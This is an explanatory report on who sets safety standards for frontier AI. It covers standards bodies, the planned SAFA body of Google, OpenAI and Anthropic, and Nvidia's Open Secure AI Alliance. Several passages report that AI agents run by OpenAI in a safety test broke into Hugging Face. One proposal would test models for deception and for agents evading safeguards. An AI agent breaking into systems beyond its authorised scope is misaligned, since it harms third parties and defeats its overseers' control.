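# Who sets safety standards for frontier AI: industry standards bodies and rival coalitions

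## What is a standards body, and what would one for frontier AI do?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, plan to set up a body to write safety standards for such models, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September. Nvidia, Microsoft and many other firms, which also say they stand for safety, have joined a separate coalition for shared safety and security tools, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

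A standards body is an organisation that writes down how to do something, or how good a thing must be, so that many parties can rely on the same text. Such standards exist for paper sizes, screw threads and bicycle helmets. Most of these bodies cannot punish anyone, so their influence depends on who helps write the standards, who checks the results, and whether buyers, courts or legislators choose to rely on them.

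### One rule, from draft to penalty

A rule might require that, before a developer releases a new AI model, someone test how much it would help a person carry out a cyberattack. That rule creates four jobs: writing the test, running it, vouching for the tester, and acting if the model fails.

The work starts with writing a *specification*, a detailed statement of requirements such as which hacking exercises to set, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what score is too high. A specification becomes a *standard* when a body approves it for common use. Definitions differ on what that approval requires. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the definition from ISO and IEC, the international organisations for standards in general and for electrical technology. It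 requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* also includes documents that aren't based on consensus, as long as compliance is voluntary. A text agreed among three labs might therefore count as a standard in trade law but not under ISO's definition. The looser everyday sense is more useful here. In that sense, a standard is any documented set of requirements or methods for common use, voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

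Whoever writes the test also has to decide what kind of requirement to set. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the choice with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge, which rules out a steel pipe that might perform better. For the cyber rule, a design standard would prescribe a particular filter on the model's answers, while a performance standard would require that a novice with the model's help get no further into a protected network than a novice without it. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. They also warn about coverage: meeting a standard for a coffee pot's cord shows little about whether the pot is safe if the standard doesn't cover the heating element. A cyber standard would have the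 same gap if it covered only what a model writes in a chat window and not what it does when it can run software itself.

The next step is *conformity assessment*, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. After a model is tested, somebody must still review the result and state that the model meets the requirement. This statement is called a *supplier's declaration* if the developer makes it and a *certification* if an independent party does. According to Carnahan and Phelps, buyers and regulators generally accept a supplier's declaration where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter the sale of faulty products, or where someone can take a faulty product off the market. The last condition cannot be met for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

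For AI models, the tester may be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a government office. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates models. Industry insiders doubt it has the expertise and money to examine the most complex ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). As of 25 September 2026, the three labs were still considering whether their own body should also test models.

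A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. In *accreditation*, a separate organisation confirms that a testing laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The labs' plan provides for this kind of check. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body would set standards for certifying outside auditors, as well as for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents.

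Certified models would also need to be checked after they go on sale, as radio transmitters already are. The US Federal Communications Commission relies on private certifiers to approve transmitters, and requires those certifiers to retest samples of approved devices and report every year. AI models need this more than transmitters do, because a developer can retrain a certified model or connect it to new tools, and the certificate then no longer describes the product in use.

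Suppose, finally, that the model fails. The standard supplies only a result, so someone with authority over the developer has to decide that the release cannot go ahead. *Regulation* provides that authority, because compliance is mandatory and the state can punish a breach. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for this. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has yet to publish a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for deciding which companies it would cover. As for the three labs' plan, Stan notes that as of 28 September 2026 nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

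A pledge is weaker than either. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

### Three kinds of body

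Three kinds of organisation could write the cyber test, and they treat both outsiders and their own members very differently.

| | Formal standards organisation | Industry consortium | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join** | In the US, anyone with a direct and material interest; at ISO, national bodies | Firms that accept the founders' terms | Firms in the industry, which the law may oblige to join |
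| **Who votes** | A panel with a balance of interests, or national bodies | Members, on terms that the consortium sets itself | Usually a board, under the body's own charter and any law above it |
| **Who pays** | Participants and buyers of the published standards | Members | Members |
| **What happens to a member that disobeys** | Usually nothing, though a certifier may withdraw a certificate | At worst, expulsion | Discipline, such as a fine, a suspension or expulsion |

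The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write formal standards in the US. Under its rulebook (ANSI, 2025), which it confirmed in February 2026 as still in effect (ANSI, 2026), a standards developer may not reserve votes for its own members or impose undue financial barriers to participation. It must seek out users as well as producers. For safety standards, the customary test of balance is that no single category of interest holds more than a third of the seats on the voting panel, a stricter limit than for other subjects. Consensus can fall short of unanimity, and ANSI gives the example of a ballot in which a majority of the panel votes and two-thirds of those voting approve. But the developer must try to resolve every objection, answer the objector in writing and provide a route of appeal.

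Countries vote on international standards through their national bodies. The 1994 rules of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology required approval from 75 per cent of the national bodies voting before publication (ISO/IEC, 1994). ISO and IEC's current procedures require "the resolution of substantial objections".

These rules apply only to the organizations that write standards. Someone harmed by an American National Standard can ask for its withdrawal, but a company that ignores the standard breaks no ANSI rule. The rules would also affect the labs' plan if its founders sought accreditation, because a panel on which AI developers cast every vote on a safety standard would fail the one-third test.

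A consortium does not have to give outsiders any of these protections. Its founders decide whom to admit and how to vote, and a few engineers from firms with a shared problem can agree on a specification without waiting for a public comment period. This is faster, but the result reflects the interests of those who took part. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, is a consortium of this kind.

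A self-regulatory organisation also has power over members who disobey. That power is weaker if members can resign and stay in business. Most US brokers cannot, because the law requires them to belong to FINRA, the body the three labs have taken as their model.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The easiest way to make a voluntary standard legally binding is through a purchase contract. A bank or a ministry that buys access to an AI model can require a certificate, and a seller who signs the contract is then obliged to meet the standard. Carnahan and Phelps observe that buyers increasingly depend on such formal assurance because they can rarely inspect a product themselves. This approach works less well for the cyber test, because the victim of an AI-assisted attack is usually not a party to the contract, and a buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect other people.

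Insurers have a more direct interest, at least when they cover the victim or the developer's liability. They can charge more or refuse cover when a client does not meet a standard. Fire insurers in the 1890s backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they were paying for the fires that bad wiring caused. They could compare wiring with claims, but an insurer of a frontier AI developer has hardly any claims to go on, so it can't easily tell which test, if any, justifies a discount.

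After harm has occurred, a court hearing a negligence case decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side may offer an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. A developer that skipped a cyber test all its competitors ran would have to explain why. Following industry practice is a useful defence but not a decisive one. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather reports, even though most of the trade had not fitted radios either.

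Regulators can reason the same way without waiting for a lawsuit. In an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had repeatedly hinted that complying with "independent standards" might help a company show that it obeys the laws the commission enforces.

A standard has the most force when a law cites it. O'Keefe and his co-authors describe the usual American sequence: experts in an industry converge on good practice, a private body turns some of it into a standard, and a legislature or agency then "incorporates it by reference", making the private text legally binding. The EU tends to pass a law in general terms first and then ask standards organisations to supply the detail. Governments can also use private testers as well as private standards. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises private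 laboratories to test workplace products if they meet two ISO/IEC standards and the agency's own rules, and it continues to audit them.

O'Keefe and colleagues list several drawbacks of this arrangement. Industry employees fill many of the seats, which raises the risk of capture. The public has less say than it does over a statute. Many standards cost hundreds of dollars a copy. These drawbacks also help explain why companies compete to write standards that nobody is currently required to follow. When legislators act, it is much easier for them to adopt a finished text with a record of use than to write a new one.

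### Which models, and whose promises

A standard for frontier AI must specify which models it covers, and the usual definitions do not do this clearly. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) applied the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Australia's announcement of November 2026 has similar wording. Both definitions sensibly keep pace with the technology, but a company cannot tell from either whether its models are covered. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines who bears the cost of the tests. Under the three labs' plan, the new body would choose the threshold, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. Meta and many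 developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

Much of what such a standard would cover already exists as company policy. A *safety framework* is a document in which a lab links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. As the UK government describes it, the lab names a level of risk in advance, such as a model that makes cyberattacks significantly more likely. It commits to specific safeguards at that level and prepares to pause development or release if they are not ready. Unless outsiders get a role, the lab writes the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and can revise the document when it likes. ETV Bharat lists setting practical benchmarks for these public promises among the main jobs of the labs' planned body.

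### Why frontier AI is hard to standardise

Two competent laboratories will more or less agree on the pressure at which a water pipe bursts. In October 2023, the UK government hoped for AI thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It conceded in the same document that "the nascent science of AI evaluation" made it unlikely that any set of predefined tests would catch every risk reliably. Evaluators have learned a good deal since, but a low score is still ambiguous. A model may score low on a cyberattack test because it cannot carry out the attack, or because the tester failed to find the prompt, tool or second model that would have made the attack work, and a pass mark written into a standard does not distinguish between the two.

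ANSI's procedure for approving a standard can also take longer than frontier labs take to release new models. It allows 30 days for comments on the announcement of a new project. If a commenter asserts that the project duplicates or conflicts with another standard, the two sides have up to 90 more days to meet, and the draft normally cannot go out for public review until they have met. An interested party in a WTO member country may then ask for 60 days to comment on the draft, with an exception for matters of safety. These periods can add up to 180 days, on top of the time needed to draft the standard, answer objections and hear appeals.

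Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about what the international bodies can do. The interviewees credited these bodies with a strong reputation, sound procedures and broad representation, but doubted that they could keep up with the speed and complexity of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal organisations should concentrate on well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop partner organisations for the technical questions at the leading edge. Their case study was fairness and bias in language models, so applying their findings to cyberattack tests is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the complaint about speed hardly depends on the subject. A reader who replied to the essay by O'Keefe et al. argued that standards mostly spread good practice from the firms that invent it to everybody else,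 which improves the weaker firms but does little to change the leaders. In frontier AI, the leaders are the companies whose models cause the most concern, and three of them are now offering to write the standards.

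## How did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic come to plan their own standards body?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating on safety standards three years before anyone reported the current plan. On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including these three, promised the White House they would set up or join a forum for developing shared standards on frontier AI safety. Five days later, the three and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum.

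### The Frontier Model Forum

The founders set up the Forum to advance safety research, identify good practice in building and releasing models, share what it learned with governments and academics, and support the use of AI on problems such as cancer detection and climate change. A company could join if it developed frontier models, as the Forum defined them, and showed a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

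Most of the Forum's output is papers giving guidance on what a safety framework should contain, how to assess dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds and how to use outside assessors. In October 2023 it and several philanthropies announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research outside the companies. In March 2025 it said that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. That agreement probably matters more than the papers, because a flaw in one lab's model often exists in its competitors' models too.

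None of this lets the Forum overrule a member. A company that ignores its paper on capability testing pays no fine, and the Forum has no right to enter a lab to examine a model. Its members would also have trouble agreeing on anything strict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and ETV Bharat reports that Meta believes each developer should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

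According to 李, the new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), is meant to be an industry mechanism that has more power to carry out its decisions and could take a direct part in testing. This would address the Forum's main weakness, but it is a journalist's description, not the founders' own explanation. A person who had worked on the Forum's projects told reporters that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by creating another institution.

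For the Forum's first few years, its weakness did its members little harm, because no US official tried to stop them from releasing anything until the summer of 2026.

### Washington improvises

In late May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an executive order on advanced AI, and the White House had already invited executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he shelved the order after an overnight pressure campaign by Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Trump signed a version on 2 June. Lennett calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed order, but Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes the signed order as slimmed down.

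The June order is separate from the later draft order on a standards body, although some of the same people fought over both. The June order directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and both the May draft and the signed text state that nothing in them authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

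Later that month the government stopped two models anyway, using a different power. It froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. These details come from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), in which Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

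The episode gave the labs a commercial reason to want rules, on top of any safety reasons they had. A company that knows what a test involves and how long it takes can plan a launch around it, which is impossible with an order that arrives overnight and has no stated conditions for lifting it.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Hassabis proposed that the US establish a standards body for frontier AI, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He had spent months before publication briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. His model was FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, which is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and Hassabis wanted enough to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need.

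The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and set thresholds for them. Any model that crossed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published its weights. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would submit Frontier-class models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models' capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. It might also look for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards.

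Hassabis also proposed that the body update its evaluations perhaps every three months and drop those on which models already score near the maximum. At first it would design the tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would build its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the body had shown its tests to be "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis added that the body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

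The plan is fairly detailed for an essay of its length, but it leaves the most contested decisions open. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests were robust enough to be mandatory. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a lab that delivered its model two days before launch would arguably have complied. In the essay, he promises a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but the labs could still hold most of the votes. He described a board with an independent majority only in the interview with Axios, and the published account doesn't say who would appoint it.

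A reluctant company also has no obvious reason to volunteer. Hassabis's answer was prestige, because having a model that needed testing would show that a lab mattered. That may appeal to a company that wants recognition as a leader, but it is a weak incentive for one that is behind and wants to release quickly.

Including open-weight models was bound to cause trouble. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber capabilities, and much graver biological and nuclear ones, could exist in open-source models that no government could control. If so, the review before release is the last useful chance to act. But a company whose strategy depends on open models would see that review as an obstacle, and would want to know how much influence its closed-model competitors had over the reviewers.

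The heads of the other two labs had different proposals, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared all three on 16 July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing in the *Financial Times*, preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three proposals targeted the few models that might cause catastrophic harm and gave governments a substantial role.

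Hassabis's version attracted the most visible support. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it within a week, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Microsoft had also helped found the Forum, but it is not one of the three companies behind SAFA.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

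In July a group of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The break-in drew attention to how far such agents can act on their own, and 李 writes that it made the labs' work on common standards more urgent. It also exposed a gap in Hassabis's proposal, because a review before release does nothing about harm that occurs while a developer is still experimenting. Rules on reporting incidents, which the labs have reportedly included in their plans for SAFA, would come closer to addressing such harm, but they apply only after something has gone wrong.

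### The executive order that stalled

The White House took up the FINRA idea almost immediately. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that Bloomberg reported on 17 July that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to people who spoke to the Hindustan Times, Bessent was interested because he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the country's banks.

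By August, a draft executive order called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies producing state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had viewed it and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*, described the proposed body as a public-private organisation that would supervise the release of AI models. Progress had reportedly stopped by the time Hess wrote on 28 August.

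Accounts of the reason for the delay differ somewhat. 李, summarising The Information's later reporting, attributes it to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Hindustan Times adds Musk, and says that all three men took their concerns about the plan to Trump himself. Stan blames a lack of support inside the administration. These explanations are compatible. Trump's officials were already divided, with Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross often pressing for more scrutiny while Sacks argued against it from outside the government, so a few calls from prominent executives could easily have been decisive. But all of this rests on unnamed sources, many of whom presumably had a side in the dispute.

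Musk's part is the hardest to interpret. On 12 September he publicly endorsed an essay in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and within days he was reported to have helped stall an industry-funded regulator. One guess consistent with both reports is that he favours restraint but distrusts a regulator that his competitors would pay for.

After the draft stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they should agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections, and the administration wasn't promoting new AI rules of its own. The government therefore seems to have asked the three companies for something like SAFA, or at least to have told them to act first, even though reports describe SAFA as a body without government oversight.

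### The talks become public

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a three-part plan for slowing down. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. Amodei also called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs had already been discussing a standards body before the essay.

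Hassabis replied to Amodei on social media the same day and pointed to his own July essay, which he now called a proposal for "an industry-wide standards body". The essay had described a body that the US would establish and the federal government would oversee. His new description didn't mention the government, but the post was short, so the omission may not mean much.

OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. It said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had publicly opposed the project two days earlier, accusing the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

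OpenAI is still asking for government rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, and on 23 September Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards for frontier AI. This supports the view that SAFA is a fallback, which the labs turned to when the version they preferred stalled in the White House. A less generous interpretation is that the labs want a private body with finished standards because it would be well placed to shape any later law. The sequence of events favours the fallback explanation, but the labs may have both motives, and SAFA could become permanent if the people running it find it comfortable.

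### The reported plan

The name SAFA first appeared on 24 September, when The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Later articles in other outlets mostly repeat this report, and Stan says her publication had not verified it independently. The table separates public statements by the companies or their leaders from claims that come only from unnamed sources.

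| Question | Said in public | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Are the three labs planning a body together?** | OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on one | They had been talking since before 12 September |
| **What would it be called?** | – | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, tentatively |
| **What would the government's role be?** | Hassabis proposed federal oversight in July | None |
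| **When would it start?** | In July Hassabis wanted his version running by the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |
| **Who would run it?** | Hassabis proposed a board with an independent majority | A working group is discussing candidates for the top posts |
| **Who could join?** | Hassabis would cover any developer whose models meet the benchmarks | Undecided |

Most of the public statements describe Hassabis's proposal, not SAFA itself. SAFA may not have the proposal's features, such as an independent majority on the board or an eventual requirement that models pass a test before release. It could not adopt the test requirement unchanged, because a private body without a law or an agency behind it has no power to keep a model off the US market.

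The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names four people in connection with the leadership: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. The group had not formally contacted everyone on its list, and the sources could not say whether all of them were still being considered. ETV Bharat, relying on the same original report, says the companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job and had also contacted Prabhakar. Nothing indicates that anyone had accepted.

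The wish list names officials from both parties, including Krishnan, who knows the administration that had just let the draft order stall. The founders seem to want a leader who can deal with Washington, so they probably don't expect the government to stay away for good.

The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit AI research organisation, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. Both know a great deal about evaluating dangerous models, but Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would need clear rules about when to step aside. The field is so small that almost everyone qualified to judge these models has worked with or for the companies that make them. Excluding them all would leave few competent people, so SAFA would probably have to rely on disclosure and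 recusal.

How the body would divide testing with CAISI is also unsettled. Some members of the working group want to add tests to those CAISI already runs, 李 reports, and it is not clear whether the two organisations would duplicate each other's work. That depends partly on the government, which has made no public commitment to work with SAFA.

### Status in early December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no reliable report that SAFA had launched, appointed a chief executive or published a membership rule. This is weak evidence about private progress, since the founders could spend months registering an organisation and hiring staff before announcing anything. It doesn't indicate failure either, because the reported target runs into early 2027. For now, it makes sense to treat SAFA as a plan that one of its three backers has confirmed in outline and whose details come from unnamed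 sources.

The three companies have also made commitments outside SAFA, not always together. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call in November but Google did not, BetaKit reported at the time. A broad declaration is weak evidence about SAFA, and Google may have had reasons unrelated to standards, but the three can't yet present a united position abroad.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly helped stall the draft order, have signed it too. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for implementing it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The three labs reportedly want SAFA to certify such auditors, but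 on the reported timetable they will have to choose theirs before SAFA has certified any.

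## Which other coalitions have formed, and who joined which?

Nvidia and Meta signed the White House Accord alongside the three labs, but neither is reported to have a role in SAFA. On 27 July 2026, 13 days after Hassabis published his proposal, Nvidia announced its own coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance. By late October it had about 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon and Dell. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not join.

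The coalitions' membership doesn't divide neatly between developers of closed and open models. Google and OpenAI signed the open letter that preceded the alliance. Microsoft has worked with both sides. Meta, whose Llama models did a lot to popularize open weights, has joined neither the alliance nor SAFA.

### The open letter

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew out of a dispute over Chinese models. By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were giving away models good enough to draw customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a wide ban on them, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that administration officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models, while David Sacks publicly championed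 open-weight AI.

A ban would have hurt any American company that had built its products on the Chinese models. If the government had justified the ban by the danger of open weights in general, it could later have applied the same reasoning to American models.

On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter asking policymakers to promote open-weight models instead, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta and Palantir were among the first signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter and counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. By early September Microsoft had stopped adding names and put the total at more than 270.

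*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues partly from history. NVIDIA's copy of the letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses. The signatories also argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because such models can be breached or misused. They conceded that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns", but in the text that Microsoft published, they asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies and opposed sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved.

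That concession probably made it easier for Google and OpenAI to sign, which they did over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature still looks odd, because a ban on cheap Chinese competitors would have helped its sales. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all released open-weight models of their own, and the letter placed no obligations on its signatories, who could keep selling closed models as before.

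Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed by 27 July. Amodei has argued that being unable to recall open weights matters more as models grow more capable.

### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia announced the alliance on the Monday after the letter. It had probably been working on both for a while, since three days is very little time to sign up dozens of organisations, although Tech.eu says the letter led to the alliance. The number of founders is uncertain. Engadget gave 27, while the list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published the same day, has 37 names, including Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir and SpaceXAI, the Musk company also known as xAI.

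The members have committed to developing and sharing open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Nvidia argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* that people who defend computer systems need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. It gave the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia named the model but not its country of origin, presumably because the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models that week.

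The example is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Nvidia drew. Overly strict filters caused the problem, and a closed-model company could fix that by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version. Defenders would then need the company's approval before an emergency and might have to send it their confidential logs during one. Open weights avoid both problems, but they also let an attacker run the same model without any filters.

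Nvidia can fairly say that keeping weights secret did not prevent the attack, since OpenAI's agents carried it out. But Amodei's supporters can cite the same incident, because OpenAI could shut its agents down when it found out what they had done, and nobody could do that to a hostile agent running on a downloaded model.

Nvidia and the Linux Foundation describe this danger somewhat differently. Nvidia wrote that the risks of open models "are not unique to open systems". The foundation, a US non-profit that hosts software projects which competing companies maintain together, called them "real and distinct", since no developer controls the weights after release and modified versions can be hard to trace. It still concluded that governments should encourage open models. The foundation's description is more accurate, because although a closed model can be stolen or misused, its developer can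 usually withdraw it from ordinary customers.

The alliance also has a political purpose, which Nvidia has stated openly. In the founding statement, it asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the timing at a conference in Prague in October. Tech.eu quotes him as saying that the White House and Congress were discussing new laws on closed and open models, and that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation". Nvidia also had reason to try to influence the debate over a FINRA-style regulator, which was under review at the White House when the alliance launched, though Weatherford didn't mention it.

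### Who runs it and who gets in

Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation promised neutral governance across vendors, platforms and industries. This should reassure chipmakers and cloud companies that did not want to contribute code to a project Nvidia controlled.

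The promise concerns relations among the members, but the foundation had already taken a side on the policy question by signing the open letter and joining the alliance as a founding partner. A company that wanted governments to restrict the most capable open-weight models would find little support there.

On 3 September, a day after the handover, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. The deal would give Nvidia, which founded the alliance, control of one of the alliance's best-known members and of the site where developers find most open-weight models. There is no evidence that the purchase prompted the handover, but the alliance would have had much more trouble claiming to be neutral after the purchase if Nvidia still ran it.

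On its website, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites companies, researchers and government partners to apply. They can contribute tools or research, work with related foundations on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. The invitation doesn't mention votes or fees. The alliance also screens applicants. Weatherford said in October that the Linux Foundation had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting, and that the alliance might not want some companies or countries as members, but he gave no criteria. A consortium can pick its participants this way, unlike a US standards developer that wants ANSI accreditation.

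When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was absent, Weatherford pointed to this backlog but did not say whether OpenAI had applied. The backlog is a poor explanation for why all four large companies are absent, because dozens of others got in quickly. Mistral was on the list that StorageReview published on 29 July. The alliance had more than 120 members when the Black Hat security conference opened in early August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

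The number hardly changed after that, and on 25 October Nvidia's list had 122 names, including Amazon and Cohere. The list is probably a little out of date, because it omits GitLab, a maker of software development tools that announced its membership on 19 October in *Building AI security in the open* (2026). It also slightly overstates the total, because it counts Microsoft separately from its subsidiary GitHub, and IBM separately from its subsidiary Red Hat. Google has not joined the alliance, but it has at least an indirect connection through Wiz, a listed security firm that it agreed to buy in 2025.

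Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote the open letter. He resigned on 12 November amid concerns about national security, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in the meantime. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Trump had publicly urged Nvidia to take Huang back, so the president apparently still listens to him. The alliance had been under the Linux Foundation since September, and no changes to its membership have been reported as a result of Huang's resignation or reinstatement.

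### Coalitions that cross the divide

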